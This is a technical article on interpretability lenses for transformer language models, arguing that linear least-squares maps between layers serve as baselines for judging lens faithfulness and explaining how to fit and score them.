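# Linear maps between transformer layers as baselines for judging lens faithfulness

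## What a lens reads, and why its agreement with the output needs a baseline

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, computes its next word in dozens of successive layers. Between layers, it holds only long vectors of numbers that people can't read directly. A lens is a method for turning one of these vectors into a ranked list of words. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use lenses to follow a computation from layer to layer, for instance to find the depth at which an answer first appears. They often judge a lens by how well its list matches the model's final output, which is always available for comparison. This test is weaker than it seems, because a plain matrix fitted by regression from one layer's vectors to a later layer's can also match the output well.

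### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Each token occupies a position. Each layer produces a fixed-length vector at every position, called the hidden state or, in some papers, the residual stream. In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, a hidden state has 1,600 numbers.

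A layer has two main parts. Attention gathers information from the current position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. The layer adds its result to what was already there:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's update, in the notation of *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). This notation doesn't show that, because of attention, the update at one position also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions. The lenses discussed here take only the single vector $h_\ell$ as input.

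After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Together these two operations make up the unembedding. The result is a score for each token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the hidden state, the whole output can be written in terms of any intermediate one:

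$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)\Big)\Big)$$

The remaining computation is everything the model does after layer $\ell$, including producing its output. Each update in the sum depends on a hidden state that all the earlier updates have changed, and each can bring in information from other positions. The updates are therefore not independent corrections to $h_\ell$, and no general formula gives their total from $h_\ell$ alone.

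### One formula for four lenses

The logit lens, the oldest and simplest of these methods, sets every term of the sum to zero and applies the unembedding directly to $h_\ell$. It needs no training, but it assumes that a concept at layer $\ell$ already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes. This is roughly true near the end of the network, where few updates remain, but may not be true in earlier layers.

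Belrose and colleagues identified two separate problems with it. The first is that zero is an arbitrary stand-in for the missing updates. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, whatever the text, then leaving that vector out skews every readout in the same way. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, the logit lens favored some tokens over others so consistently that its average distribution stood 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. The distance here is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal. A learned constant $b_\ell$ in place of zero takes care of this. The second problem is drift: the model may represent the same feature differently at different depths. For that they added a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which translates from the coordinates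 of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. The result is the tuned lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the readout, while the model stays frozen.

Without the subscripts, the same expression covers a whole family of lenses:

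$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A h + b)\big)$$

These lenses all replace the remaining layers with one matrix $A$ and one constant vector $b$, then apply the model's own unembedding. They differ only in how $A$ and $b$ are determined.

| Lens | Choice of $A$ | Choice of $b$ | What the choice optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Zero | Nothing |
| Linear shortcut | Least squares | Zero or fitted | Distance to the later hidden state |
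| Tuned lens | Gradient training | Gradient training | KL divergence from the final distribution |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative | Zero | Nothing; it is a measurement |

The linear shortcut in the second row is the plain regression map. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) fitted such matrices between pairs of layers so that the model could skip the layers in between. The Jacobian lens in the last row comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) averaged the derivatives of final hidden states with respect to an intermediate one over many texts. The two maps are closely related. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that the average derivative of a function equals its least-squares slope when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution.

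The last column matters most for judging a lens. Least squares uses only hidden states, not the vocabulary. The tuned lens is trained to agree with the output, so good agreement shows only that the training worked.

### Agreement with the output and faithfulness to the computation

Output agreement and computational faithfulness are easy to confuse. Output agreement is how closely a readout matches the model's final distribution, while computational faithfulness is how far the readout reflects information the model uses at the layer being read. The two can differ when a prompt requires an intermediate step that is never stated.

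To complete "The color of the planet named after the Roman god of war is" by reasoning, a model must first identify the planet as Mars and then recall that its color is "red". The word "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model has identified Mars halfway through the network but has not yet retrieved the color, a faithful readout at that depth would rank "Mars" first. That readout would score very poorly on output agreement, because the model will give "Mars" almost no probability as the next word. A readout that ranked "red" first would score very well but misdescribe the state of the computation.

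Gurnee and colleagues applied three lenses to a two-step prompt of this kind, with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced meaningless fragments below layer 58 (they number layers by percentage of depth). The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower on the list at best. The comparison shows that a lens can skip the middle step, but not how often this happens, because they chose this prompt and five others to illustrate how the methods fail.

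A single matrix can produce "red" without any reasoning, before the model has looked up the color. Suppose a hidden state is the sum of two directions, one for Mars and one for "a color is expected here". Fitting on ordinary text, where Mars and red often occur together, might give a matrix $A$ that turns the Mars direction into 2 points for "red" and 2 for "rover", and the other direction into 3 points for every color word. The totals are then 5 for "red", 3 for "blue" and 2 for "rover". (The numbers are invented and ignore normalization.) $A$ has done the second step of the question, getting from Mars to red. The model may well do the same step twenty layers later by quite different means, but the readout would be the same if it didn't. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for the early "red", which is that the early layers carry enough signal to infer what kind of token the answer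 will be, and the tuned lens then picks the most likely token of that kind.

Another possibility is that the model had already retrieved "red" by layer 38 and the later layers only carried it forward, as might happen with many familiar facts. In that case, the tuned lens was faithful and the other two lenses detected the answer late. Output agreement would be equally high under both explanations, so telling them apart requires intervening in the model as it runs, such as by replacing its representation of Mars with that of another planet and checking whether the answer changes.

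It is widely accepted in the field that a lens can extract information the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes both the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational, and warns that the tuned lens's learned maps may obscure intermediate steps. Belrose and colleagues, who introduced the tuned lens, trained it on the model's own output rather than the actual next word in the text, so that training would not reward it for learning more than the model had learned. They also removed directions from the running model to check that those that mattered to the lens also mattered to the model. Training on the model's output discourages a lens from going beyond what the model has computed by its last layer, but it still rewards a readout at layer 20 for predicting what the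 model will compute only at layer 40.

### How linear predictability produces agreement

The Mars example concerns one prompt. The general problem follows from the common formula. Suppose that across ordinary text the final hidden state is close to a linear function of the intermediate one:

$$h_L = A h_\ell + b + \text{a small error}$$

Applying the unembedding to $A h_\ell + b$ will then tend to nearly reproduce the model's own output. This argument does not depend on what layers $\ell+1$ to $L$ do, since they could be adding almost nothing or carrying out a long calculation whose result happens to correlate strongly with $h_\ell$.

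A trained lens inherits this agreement. Write $K(A,b)$ for the average KL divergence between the model's output and the readout with a given $A$ and $b$. The tuned lens searches over all matrices and all constants, and that search space includes both the least-squares solution and the logit lens's identity and zero. At the optimum, therefore,

$$K_{\text{tuned}} \le K_{\text{least squares}} \quad\text{and}\quad K_{\text{tuned}} \le K_{\text{logit}}$$

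Small violations of this inequality can occur in practice because optimization is imperfect and test data differ from training data. But the inequality largely explains why the tuned lens agrees with the output better than the logit lens does. Wherever a regression map already agrees well with the output, a properly trained tuned lens will agree at least as well, whether or not it shows what the model is doing.

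Yom Din and colleagues used regression to fit a matrix from each layer of the 48-layer GPT-2 to the last. They fitted the matrices on hidden states from random positions in 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 3,000 more sentences. From early layers, the matrix's top-ranked token matched the full model's top token in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the model's top ten in 62% to 82%. The matrix reaches this agreement with no nonlinearity and no access to other positions, even though it replaces most of the network.

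They take these figures as a sign that early hidden states often approximate the final prediction already. The early state may instead correlate with a prediction the model has yet to make, and the matrix uses that correlation. Some of the matches are presumably easy, since the next token at a random point in an encyclopedia is often a comma or a word like "the". The first choices differed in more than half of cases, so a linear map from an early layer misses a good deal of what the remaining layers contribute. The early figures are high enough to make unadjusted agreement hard to interpret, but far too low to suggest that the remaining layers are redundant.

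Part of a lens's agreement with the output may not depend on the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens over roughly the first third of the network and found that the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity there. When they removed its constant $b$, the difference between the two readouts almost vanished, so nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage in those layers came from $b$. Because $b$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the particular text, but it can raise agreement by shifting probability toward common tokens.

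### What a baseline has to measure

Researchers who used probes faced a similar problem some years earlier. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a hidden state. High accuracy might mean that the hidden state encodes the property, or only that the classifier is flexible enough to learn almost anything. Barez and colleagues describe a remedy called a control task. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference, called selectivity, counts as evidence that the hidden state encodes the property.

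A suitable control for a lens has to keep the statistical relation between the current hidden state and the later output, without claiming to reveal a computation, because a lens's agreement with the output usually rests on that relation. The linear shortcut meets both requirements. It is fitted only to reproduce a later vector, not to match words, and using it doesn't require assuming that it shows the model's intermediate steps. Random labels would be the wrong control because they measure a classifier's capacity to memorize, and a lens with one matrix per layer has little opportunity to memorize when it is tested on fresh text.

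A fair comparison requires the shortcut to start from the same hidden state at the same position as the lens and pass through the same unembedding, and the researcher must score both with the same measure on the same held-out text. A small squared error in the hidden states cannot replace this scoring, because the unembedding can magnify a small error, so a map that reproduces most of the variation may still rank the wrong token first. The researcher should also include two simpler baselines: a constant prediction that ignores the input, because of how the tuned lens behaves at early layers, and the logit lens, which shows how much agreement is available without any fitting.

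Suppose, with made-up figures, that at some layer a tuned lens matches the model's first choice 50% of the time, the linear shortcut 45% and a constant prediction 5%. The hidden state would then clearly carry information about the output. But a linear regression achieves 45 of the 50 points, so they are not evidence that the lens exposes the model's reasoning. The other five could come from training, since the tuned lens was trained on the output distribution and the shortcut was not. A lens that scored only 20% at the same layer would not necessarily be worse, because a readout can show the correct intermediate step and still count as a miss, as on the Mars prompt.

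## How to fit a linear map from one layer to a later one

A researcher can fit a linear shortcut with a frozen model, a few thousand sentences and a single regression. The regression has an exact solution, so it needs no training loop. The main risks are too little data and a solver that stops too early. Either one weakens the baseline, which makes any lens compared with it look better than it is.

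### The procedure

Yom Din and colleagues choose a source layer $\ell$ and a later target layer $\ell'$, and then take four steps:

1. Run each sentence through the model without changing the model's weights.
2. Pick one position in the sentence at random and store the hidden states there after both layers, $h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell'}$.
3. Over the training sentences, find the matrix $A$ that minimizes the summed squared distance between $A h_\ell$ and $h_{\ell'}$.
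4. Apply $A$ to hidden states from sentences outside the training set, and measure how close the results come to the true later states.

They took one sample from each of their 9,000 training and 3,000 test sentences from Wikipedia. They fitted one matrix for every pair of layers, counting the input embeddings as layer 0. For the 48-layer GPT-2, this gives 1,176 matrices, each with 2.56 million entries because a hidden state has 1,600 numbers. A single pass through the model produces the hidden states of all layers, so the extra matrices require only more regressions.

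Yom Din and colleagues did the same with a 24-layer version of BERT, which has 1,024 numbers per hidden state. BERT is an older Google model that fills in missing words rather than continuing a text, and it uses a special mask token to mark each missing word. The researchers therefore put the mask token at the chosen position before running the sentence, so all their BERT hidden states come from masked positions.

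### The closed-form solution

Stack the $n$ source hidden states as the rows of a matrix $X$, and the matching target states as the rows of $Y$. The quantity to minimize is the sum of all squared errors:

$$E(A) = \lVert Y - XA^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $A$ to zero gives

$$A\,X^\top X = Y^\top X, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

The matrix $X^\top X$ describes how the source coordinates vary together, and $Y^\top X$ describes how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. $X^\top X$ is invertible only if there are at least as many samples as source coordinates and no source coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others. Each row of $A$ contains the coefficients of a separate regression that predicts one target coordinate from all the source coordinates.

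This map always sends the zero vector to zero. Adding a constant vector $b$, the intercept, removes that restriction. For any given $A$, the best $b$ is the one that makes the average prediction equal the average target, $b = \bar y - A\bar x$. Substituting this into the error leaves the same problem as before, but with the average subtracted from every row of $X$ and $Y$. Writing $X_c$ and $Y_c$ for these centered matrices:

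$$A = Y_c^\top X_c\,(X_c^\top X_c)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar y - A\bar x$$

With unlimited data, $A$ becomes the covariance of target and source times the inverse covariance of the source. Yan and colleagues point out that this gives the best affine map (a matrix plus a constant) for any distribution of hidden states. They need the Gaussian assumption only to equate $A$ with the average derivative.

### Intercept and ridge penalty

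Yom Din and colleagues fitted their linear maps without an intercept. They wanted to know whether a linear map captures more structure than the identity, the simplest map in use, and an intercept would have made that comparison less clear. A baseline for lenses has a different purpose, and there is a strong case for including an intercept in it.

Suppose a hidden state has a single coordinate with the values 9, 10 and 11, and the later layers add 5. Regression with an intercept recovers this rule exactly. Without an intercept, the best slope is about 1.5, the predictions are 13.5, 15.0 and 16.5 instead of 14, 15 and 16, and R², the share of variation explained, is only 0.75. The loss may be smaller for a real hidden state, which may have some combination of coordinates that hardly varies and can stand in for the constant. But the tuned lens includes a constant, so a shortcut without one could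 score worse for a reason unrelated to the hidden state.

A ridge penalty adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared entries of $A$ to the error. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which maps hidden states from one model to another, uses the standard solution on centered data, where the penalty leaves the intercept alone:

$$A = Y_c^\top X_c\,(X_c^\top X_c + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

If the squared variation of the source data along a principal direction sums to $s$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalized solution in that direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This barely changes the solution in directions where the data vary a lot, and shrinks it nearly to zero where they vary very little and so provide the least evidence for estimating the map.

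Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, used a ridge penalty of 1 when they mapped each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models to the output layer. They added the penalty because correlations between coordinates make the individual entries of a plain regression matrix unstable, and they needed stable entries to measure how far a layer's vectors must rotate to line up with the output. For a baseline, only the predictions matter, and two matrices with very different entries can predict almost equally well, so the penalty is worth including only if it improves predictions on held-out text.

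The penalty strength $\lambda$ can be chosen by cross-validation. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fitted affine maps between layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with a range of penalties. For each penalty, they split the data into five parts, fitted on four and scored on the fifth, then kept the penalty with the highest R². A fixed penalty is harder to justify because its effect depends on the scale of the hidden states. If hidden states at one layer have ten times the norm of those at another, the same $\lambda$ is a hundred times weaker at the layer with the larger norms.

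The penalty also pulls the map toward zero, so a very strong penalty makes the shortcut predict the same average vector for every input. A researcher can instead regress the difference $h_{\ell'} - h_\ell$ on $h_\ell$ and add $h_\ell$ back afterward. This gives the same map if there is no penalty, but a penalty now pulls the map toward the identity, and so toward the logit lens with a constant added. That is probably the better default in late layers, where little computation remains.

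### How many samples the fit needs

For each target coordinate, the regression fits 1,600 coefficients, one per input, to 9,000 samples. With 5.6 samples per coefficient, it can fit a good deal of chance variation. The figures below illustrate the size of this effect in an idealized case and were not measured on GPT-2.

Suppose the hidden states are Gaussian, the best possible linear map leaves 30% of the target's variation unexplained, and this remainder behaves like independent noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.30$. Write $p$ for the number of inputs. On the training data, the fitted values can match any pattern in a $p$-dimensional space, so they absorb a fraction $p/n$ of the noise:

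$$\text{training error} = \sigma^2\Big(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Big) = 0.30 \times \Big(1 - \frac{1600}{9000}\Big) \approx 0.25$$

On new data the absorbed noise does harm, because it has distorted the coefficients. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, proved that least squares never does better on average at new inputs than at fresh targets for the old inputs, where the error is already $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$ if the true relation is linear. For Gaussian inputs there is an exact formula, and *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. The errors in the coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$, the average of this matrix is $\sigma^2\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs, and a new input picks up an equal share of error from each of the $p$ directions:

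$$\text{held-out error} = \sigma^2\Big(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big) = 0.30 \times \Big(1 + \frac{1600}{7399}\Big) \approx 0.365$$

The true R² of 0.70 would appear as 0.75 on the training data and about 0.635 on held-out data. The training figure overstates how linear the relation is. The held-out figure is a fair score for this matrix, but it understates how well a linear map fitted on more data could do.

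Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case, so non-Gaussian hidden states would not reduce the error much. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) shows that with the same kind of noise, the excess error is at least $\sigma^2 p/(n-p+1)$ for any input distribution, which also comes to 0.365 in total. The noise assumption is less realistic, since a transformer's later layers are deterministic. A linear map's error comes partly from missing information from other positions and partly from missing a nonlinear function of $h_\ell$.

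The same formula gives a rough idea of how much each published design inflates the unexplained share on held-out data:

| Fit | Inputs | Training samples | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yom Din and colleagues, GPT-2 | 1,600 | 9,000 | 22% |
| Yom Din and colleagues, BERT | 1,024 | 9,000 | 13% |
| Szablewski and Masiak, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 150,000 | 1.6% |
| Chang and Bergen, GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 128,000 | 1.0% |

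The last two rows don't account for the ridge penalty, which lowers the inflation, or the overlap between tokens from the same passage, which raises it. As a rule of thumb, 20 samples per input dimension keep the inflation near 5%, and 100 keep it near 1%. For the 48-layer GPT-2, that means about 34,000 tokens for 5% and 162,000 for 1%.

The held-out R² can also depend on which text is sampled. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) regressed the output of single feed-forward networks on their input, using the exact affine solution. For one late block of the smallest GPT-2, the held-out R² was 0.67 with about 15,000 tokens and 0.74 with about 30,000. The Gaussian formula accounts for only about 0.01 of that rise, and Whipp attributes the difference to which text was in the sample. When Whipp divided the text into five contiguous stretches and held out each in turn,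 the same block averaged 0.43. This block was the least stable of the 36 in the study, and most varied far less. Still, a baseline that relies on one split could be off by a similar amount without anyone noticing.

### Layers, positions and text

For a comparison with a lens, the target should be the last hidden state before the final normalization, so that both readouts use the same unembedding. Intermediate targets help locate where linear prediction fails. Chaining maps between neighboring layers should not replace a direct fit to the last layer, because the product of the chained matrices is a single matrix and cannot have a smaller training error than the direct fit.

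Sampling one random position per sentence gives nearly independent samples but requires a full pass through the model for each pair. Using every position takes far less compute per pair, but neighboring tokens share most of their context. If tokens from the same passage appear in both the training and test sets, the held-out score is too optimistic, so each document should be assigned entirely to one set. Whipp kept each fold contiguous for this reason.

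Single sentences also give the later layers little earlier text to draw on. Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on chunks of 2,048 tokens, which provide much more. A shortcut fitted on isolated sentences and then tested on long documents would be at a disadvantage unrelated to linearity. The simplest remedy is to fit the shortcut on the same text, and at the same positions, as the lens.

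How much the choice of text matters depends on the model. Yom Din and colleagues tested this with the 24-layer versions of GPT-2 and BERT and a second corpus of 10,000 sentences from English news in 2020, of which they used 9,000 for fitting and 1,000 for testing. When they fitted and tested within the news corpus, the results were almost the same as within Wikipedia. They then exchanged the maps and recorded how often the top-ranked token still matched the model's own, relative to a map fitted on the right corpus:

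| Map fitted on | Tested on | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Wikipedia | −5.5% | −0.1% |
| Wikipedia | News | −8% | +1.1% |

They conclude that the maps capture general features of the model's computation. The BERT figures support this well. GPT-2's losses are modest but large enough to matter in a close comparison between a lens and a baseline. The difference may arise because all of BERT's hidden states come from the same mask token, while GPT-2's come from whatever word was at the position. Both corpora are also edited English prose, which is very different from computer code or chat.

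Whipp refitted the maps on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and found that R² for a given block changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average and by up to about 0.20. The degree of linear predictability is therefore fairly stable across these texts, but because the maps were refitted for each text, this doesn't show that one fixed matrix works on all of them.

### Full and low-rank matrices

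Storing a full matrix for every layer uses a lot of memory. For Phi-3 Mini, which has 32 layers and 3,072 numbers per hidden state, the matrices to the last layer would add about 292 million parameters. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) replaces each matrix with the product of two thin ones. The first reduces the hidden state to 1% of its dimensions, and the second expands it to full size again. For the 48-layer GPT-2, the reduced state has 16 dimensions. The two thin matrices have 51,200 entries, and a normalization step before them adds 6,400 parameters. The total is 57,600, more than 97% fewer than the 2.56 million in a full matrix.

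The narrow maps matched the model's output less often than full matrices in all three models Seshadri tested. They still did better than the identity up to at least half of the model's depth, even though they discard 99% of the dimensions. In the last layers the identity did better, as one would expect from the additive structure of a transformer. Near the end, the final hidden state is the current one plus a few updates, and a map through 16 dimensions cannot pass on the other 1,584. Adding a narrow correction to the identity would avoid this problem.

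Seshadri (2025), in *One Jump Is All You Need*, used a single narrow map for all source layers. For GPT-2, the map fitted at layer 26 did nearly as well across the network as a separate map for each layer. It also did better than a map trained on hidden states from all the layers, possibly because mixing layers made the training data noisier.

These simplifications make sense when the goal is to save computation, but they put a baseline at a disadvantage because a tuned lens has a full matrix at every layer. Szablewski and Masiak estimated how many of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions carry linearly predictable information into layer 10, and found about 2,200 from the layer just before and about 1,290 from ten layers before. They warn that rank beyond these numbers mainly fits noise, which is a reason to reduce the rank when data are scarce, but both estimates are far above 1% of the dimensions.

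### When gradient descent stops too early

Seshadri fitted the narrow maps by gradient descent, and a researcher might well do the same for a full matrix. Whipp found that this can give a much worse fit than the exact solution. On an early feed-forward block of GPT-2, a linear layer trained by gradient descent reached an R² of only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution reached 0.95.

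Gradient descent converges slowly here because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number of their covariance matrix, which is the ratio of the largest variance along any direction to the smallest, was about $3\times10^7$ for this block. In the simplest form of gradient descent, the largest variance limits the step size, because longer steps would overshoot in that direction. With a safe step size, the error in a direction with $1/c$ of the largest variance shrinks to a fraction $(1-1/c)^t \approx e^{-t/c}$ of its initial value after $t$ steps. When $c$ is 30,000, about 90% of the error is left after 3,000 steps and about 19% after 50,000. Whipp estimates that the linear layer needs around 50,000 steps to converge.

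If training stops before the linear map converges, it is easy to mistake the remaining error for evidence of nonlinear computation. The loss curve may look flat, and R² may be stable across runs, because every run learns slowly in the same directions. A lens compared with this baseline will look better than it should, because the baseline is weaker than the best linear map.

Whipp's example concerns one feed-forward network rather than a stack of whole layers, so the size of the gap won't carry over directly. But hidden states have the same kind of uneven variance. In the open model Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that two coordinates dominate the covariance from layer 4 onward. Slow convergence may also partly explain why Seshadri's narrow map collapsed on GPT-2 without the normalization step but was stable with it.

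The exact solution avoids the problem but can be numerically inaccurate. Single-precision arithmetic carries about seven significant digits, and inverting a matrix with a condition number of $3\times10^7$ can lose all of them in the weakest directions. Double precision, a solver that works on $X$ without forming $X^\top X$, or a small ridge penalty will deal with this.

### Least squares and KL divergence

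The tuned lens has the same form as an affine shortcut and differs only in its objective and training. Least squares takes much less computation. It adds up $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top X$ in one pass over the data, then solves one system of equations per source layer. For the 48-layer GPT-2, the sums take about 5 million multiplications per token. A step of tuned-lens training computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, which takes about 80 million multiplications per token for a vocabulary of 50,000, before the backward pass.

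Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in all. Training a full set of lenses takes under an hour on eight GPUs, which is little compute by the standards of the field. They used about 7,000 times as many samples as Yom Din and colleagues, so a comparison between the two published recipes would partly reflect the difference in the amount of data.

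The objectives also weigh errors differently. If $\delta$ is a small error in the predicted final hidden state and $p$ is the model's output distribution, then, ignoring normalization,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top W_U^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W_U\,\delta$$

Least squares uses $\delta^\top\delta$ instead. The matrix between $\delta^\top$ and $\delta$ in the KL expression depends on $p$. If it were the same for every token, the least-squares map would minimize both expressions, because it already predicts each target coordinate as well as a linear map can. With two candidate words, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the difference between their scores adds about $p(1-p)\varepsilon^2/2$ to the KL divergence, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is about 25 times as large when the words are equally likely as when one has a probability of 99%. Training on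 KL divergence therefore gives more weight to contexts where the model's prediction is uncertain, while least squares weights errors equally in all contexts, including those where small errors barely change the output.

Tuned lenses and least-squares maps differ more when the hidden state does not determine the final scores. Suppose that for one hidden state, the final scores of three words are (10, 0, 6) half of the time and (0, 10, 6) the other half, depending on earlier words that are not part of the map's input. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the average of the scores, (5, 5, 6), which the softmax turns into probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. The third word becomes the most likely, although the model never ranks it first. The prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the two probability distributions, about 49%, 49% and 2%. A tuned lens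 is trained to minimize KL divergence, so it can move toward this second prediction and agree better with the model's output than a least-squares map that uses exactly the same information.

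## How to score the fit

A linear shortcut predicts a hidden state, which the unembedding converts into a probability for every possible next word. R² and cosine similarity measure how well the predicted hidden state fits, while top-1 agreement, precision at k, surprisal and KL divergence evaluate the next-word probabilities. The two kinds of score can disagree completely, because much of the variation in a hidden state often lies along one or two directions that barely affect the next word.

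### Scores for the hidden state

For one coordinate $j$ of the target, let $y_{ij}$ be the true value in test sample $i$, $\hat y_{ij}$ the predicted value and $\bar y_j$ the average. Then

$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij})^2}{\sum_i (y_{ij}-\bar y_j)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always predicting the average. Below zero, it does worse than that. A hidden state has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and papers combine their scores in two ways:

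$$R^2_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j R^2_j, \qquad R^2_{\text{var}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (y_{ij}-\hat y_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j} (y_{ij}-\bar y_j)^2}$$

Coordinate-averaged R² weights all $d$ coordinates equally, while variance-weighted R² weights each coordinate by its variance. Papers often call either one R², but the two can differ greatly. For one early feed-forward block of GPT-2, Whipp's variance-weighted R² was 0.996, while the median coordinate's R² was only 0.16. Yom Din and colleagues report the coordinate average, which is the default in scikit-learn's `sklearn.metrics.r2_score`. The values from Whipp in the previous section are variance-weighted.

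A single coordinate that hardly varies can distort the coordinate average. Even a small error is large relative to that coordinate's variance, so its score can be hugely negative. Among 100 coordinates, one score of −50 lowers the average by about 0.5, so the median is a safer summary.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between the predicted and true vectors:

$$\cos(\hat y, y) = \frac{\hat y \cdot y}{\lVert \hat y\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

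Average cosine similarity ignores vector length, which makes some sense for a target just before the final normalization, where the model rescales the vector. But it can rank two fits in the opposite order from R². Whipp's best linear map for an early GPT-2 block had an R² of 0.95 and an average cosine of 0.65, while the map for a late block had an R² of 0.74 and an average cosine of 0.85. A likely reason is that R² adds up squared errors, so the samples with the largest vectors dominate it, whereas average cosine counts every sample equally.

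### Scores for the words

Let $p$ be the model's final distribution at some position and $q$ the readout's. Suppose $p$ gives "red" 50%, "blue" 30%, "green" 15% and "pink" 5%, while $q$ gives "blue" 60%, "red" 30%, "green" 5% and "pink" 5%. The table uses natural logarithms, so surprisal and KL divergence are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Score, averaged over positions | What it measures at one position | Value here | Value if $q = p$ |
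|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | Whether $p$ and $q$ have the same first choice | 0 | 1 |
| Precision at k | Whether the first choice of $q$ is among the top k of $p$ | 1 for k ≥ 2 | 1 |
| Surprisal | $-\log p(\text{first choice of } q)$ | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ | 0.21 | 0 |

The definitions of precision at k and surprisal used here come from Yom Din and colleagues. Both scores are computed by looking up the readout's top-ranked word in the model's distribution. Precision at k could instead check whether the model's top-ranked word is among the readout's top k, but the two versions agree only at k = 1. For example, if a readout ranks a word outside the model's top ten first and the model's top-ranked word second, its precision at 10 is 0 under the Yom Din definition and 1 under the reverse. The Yom Din definition also gives a readout that always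 ranks "the" first full credit for precision at 10 wherever "the" is among the model's top ten.

Both scores depend only on the readout's first choice, not on its confidence or lower-ranked words. Surprisal does give partial credit for a plausible wrong word, but its best possible value is above zero because the model itself is uncertain. Readers need that minimum, the average of $-\log \max_v p(v)$, to judge a surprisal score.

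KL divergence compares the whole distributions, and Belrose and colleagues put the model's distribution first, as in the table. This direction heavily penalizes a readout for giving little probability to a word that is likely under the model. If the model is split 50/50 between two words and the readout 99/1, the divergence is 1.61 nats in this direction and 0.64 in the other. KL divergence also mixes ranking with confidence, so a readout with exactly the right ranking can score badly because its probabilities are too flat. Top-1 agreement has the opposite problem, since it counts a swap between words at 41% and 40% as a complete miss, although the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats. Reporting both kinds of score therefore helps. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) does this for protein language models, pairing KL divergence with the overlap between the two top-k lists.

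Researchers also differ on how much of the vocabulary to include. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which compares compressed language models with their originals, restricts KL divergence to the top k tokens on the grounds that the model would never generate the rest. This saves a lot of storage, but the values aren't comparable with KL divergence over the full vocabulary.

### Outlier dimensions

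In many transformers, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, call them rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. One layer earlier, the hidden states of two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of it. A map that returned the hidden state of another random token would therefore average about 0.98 on cosine similarity at that layer.

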